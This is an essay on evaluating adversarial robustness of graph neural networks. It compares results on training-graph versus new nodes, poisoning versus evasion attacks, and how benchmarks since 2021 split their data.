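The table compares adversarially trained GPRGNN models on test nodes that were in the training graph and on new ones. The attack, PR-BCD, has a global budget of 25%.

| Network | Nodes in training graph: no attack | Under attack | New nodes: no attack | Under attack |
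|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.0% | 81.6% | 79.9% | 66.3% |
| Cora-ML | 81.8% | 81.7% | 82.5% | 69.0% |
| Citeseer | 71.8% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 64.3% |

The attack seems to have no effect on accuracy for nodes from the training graph, but it lowers accuracy on new nodes by 8 to 14 percentage points. The comparison is inexact because the models in the left half were trained against a budget of 100% and those in the right half against 20%, and the budgets refer to different sets of edges. Accuracy without an attack is similar in both halves, so checking ordinary accuracy would not reveal the memorising.

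A transductive test with a large budget exaggerates the difference between an undefended GCN and a defence that has memorised the answers. The large budget makes the GCN look weaker than it would be against a realistic attacker, while the defence loses almost no accuracy. We should therefore not expect the error from testing on training nodes to cancel the error from large budgets.

### Results on new nodes

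To measure robustness without the leak, Gosch and colleagues removed the validation and test nodes from the training graph and added them back only for evaluation. On most networks, they trained on 20 labeled papers per class, validated on another 20 per class, and tested on a random 10% of all papers. The remaining papers stayed in the training graph without labels. Self-training still produced pseudo-labels, but only for these papers.

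The table shows how much each part of their method contributed. It gives accuracy at a 25% budget under LR-BCD, their attack with both global and local limits.

| Network | GCN | GPRGNN | GPRGNN with self-training | GPRGNN with self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 45.3% | 50.8% | 63.7% | 70.1% |
| Cora | 47.9% | 61.7% | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| Cora-ML | 48.5% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 74.4% |
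| Pubmed | 52.8% | 54.0% | 61.8% | 74.7% |

On Citeseer, the full method kept 70.1% accuracy under attack, against 45.3% for a standard GCN and 61.5% for Soft Median, the strongest earlier defence in the comparison. The attack lowered the full method's accuracy by 3.6 points, from 73.7%.

About half of the 24.8-point advantage over the GCN came from self-training, and the rest was split about evenly between the more flexible model and adversarial training. The pseudo-labels no longer covered the test nodes, so the gain from self-training cannot come from leakage. More labelled examples probably make the model better in general. Part of the benefit of self-training in the transductive tests may therefore have been genuine too, although those tests cannot separate it from memorising.

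Adversarial training contributed between 2.4 points (on Cora) and 12.9 points (on Pubmed). These figures are averages over three random splits, with standard errors of up to about four points, so the gain on Cora could be due to chance.

Arxiv, the large citation network, provides a stricter test of adversarial training. Every training paper has a label, so self-training has no unlabeled training papers to label. The papers are also split by date, so the test papers are newer than the training papers, as they would be in practice. A random split can put an old paper in the test set and the papers that cite it in the training set.

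Here adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy under a 5% attack only from 54.6% to 55.9%, and lowered its accuracy without an attack by one point. APPNP, a less flexible model, gained more under attack, from 52.4% to 56.5%, but lost 2.4 points without one. I therefore don't expect the large gains on the small networks to carry over to every graph.

### Attacks that come before training

The memory argument applies only if the defender had the clean graph. In 2018, Zügner and colleagues had already rejected evasion tests as unrealistic for transductive learning, so their attacker has to allow for retraining. The attacker chooses a changed graph $G'$ that makes the target's prediction as wrong as possible for a model with weights

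$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; G')$$

where $L$ is the ordinary training loss. A wrapper that stores the training graph would now store $G'$, including the attacker's edges, and return the same predictions as the unwrapped model. Nettack's direct attacks on the GCN succeeded in tests with retraining, so memorising could not have prevented them.

Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, object to how such poisoning tests use the idea of an unnoticeable change. A defender who has the original graph can train on it, and one who doesn't can't compare the changed graph with it, so requiring the attacker to keep the two similar makes little sense. They conclude that researchers should define unnoticeability from the defender's point of view.

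This is a good objection to tests like Nettack's degree constraint, but it does not show that poisoning tests are pointless. A defender without the clean graph may still know roughly what such graphs look like, or may have older statistics. HideNSeek's edge scorer doesn't need the clean graph either, since it trains on the attacked graph alone. A limit on changes can also describe what the attacker is able to do, even if nobody compares the clean and attacked graphs.

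The right test depends on when an attacker could have had access to the data. Zheng and colleagues consider a company that trains a model on trusted data and then uses it to classify new users. An inductive evasion test fits this case, and would also suit a bank that trains on accounts it has already investigated and then screens new ones.

A transductive poisoning test fits an online shop that wants to classify its existing customers from reviews and purchases. Zügner and colleagues list classifying online shoppers by type as one use of node classification, and note that fraudsters often manipulate online reviews. The shop's data would already contain some fake reviews when it was collected, so the shop would have no clean copy of the data to store.

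Many real systems need both tests. If a bank retrains its model every month, forged payments that mislead the current model will become part of next month's training data.

It is harder to find a use for a transductive evasion test. Zügner and colleagues also mention predicting protein roles in an interaction network. If the network is complete and has not been tampered with, researchers can calculate the predictions once and store them, so later changes to the file do not affect them. Gosch and colleagues argue that robustness to evasion matters most when the data can also change naturally, because the model then has to accept genuine changes while resisting malicious ones.

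### How studies have split their data since 2021

Zheng and colleagues noticed the problem two years before Gosch and colleagues proved their propositions. In the 2020 KDD Cup competition, attackers added fake nodes to a large academic network whose test nodes were available during training. Defenders could memorise the genuine nodes and treat any other node as fake. The Graph Robustness Benchmark therefore keeps validation and test nodes out of training. Chen and colleagues also used this inductive approach, so memorising the test nodes cannot explain their results on fake nodes.

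The benchmark uses 60% of nodes for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing. To sort the test nodes by difficulty, Zheng and colleagues set aside the 5% of nodes with the fewest links and the 5% with the most, divide the rest into three equal groups by degree, and draw a third of the test nodes from each group.

On Aminer, a citation network of about 660,000 papers, the injection attack TDGIA cut the accuracy of an undefended GAT from 59.9% to 42.4% in the group of test nodes with the fewest links, but only from 75.8% to 75.0% in the group with the most. A test set's mix of degrees can therefore greatly affect measured robustness, even if the model trained on none of the test nodes.

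Studies from 2025 and 2026 use both settings. Akhondzadeh and colleagues cite the memory argument as their reason for testing EvA inductively. They use 10% of nodes each for training, validation and testing, and leave the rest unlabelled (they report this share as 60%, but the other figures imply 70%). They sample the nodes at random instead of taking equal numbers from each class because they consider this more realistic. They also report transductive results for completeness.

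*AuditVotes* (2025), which develops a defence with provable guarantees, also excludes validation and test nodes from the training graph to avoid this problem.

*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) accepts the criticism but follows earlier work in keeping the transductive setting, and leaves the more realistic inductive setting to future research. Its method gives each node a set of possible classes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability. The defender trains the model and calibrates the sets on the clean graph before the attacker changes it.

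The large 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues is also transductive, with 10% of nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They criticise the Graph Robustness Benchmark for omitting poisoning and attacks on single nodes, and they test every attack both with and without retraining. But they use the clean graph to choose settings such as the number of layers, and a defender facing a real poisoning attack would not have that graph.

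Running both tests on the same model can also reveal memorising. The wrapped model would resist every evasion attack, but under poisoning it would do no better than the model inside it. A defence that relies on memory should therefore do much better against evasion than against poisoning. GNNGuard, which drops links between dissimilar nodes, does only slightly better. With one changed edge per target on Cora, seven attacks succeeded on 6% to 8% of its targets by evasion and on 7% to 10% by poisoning.
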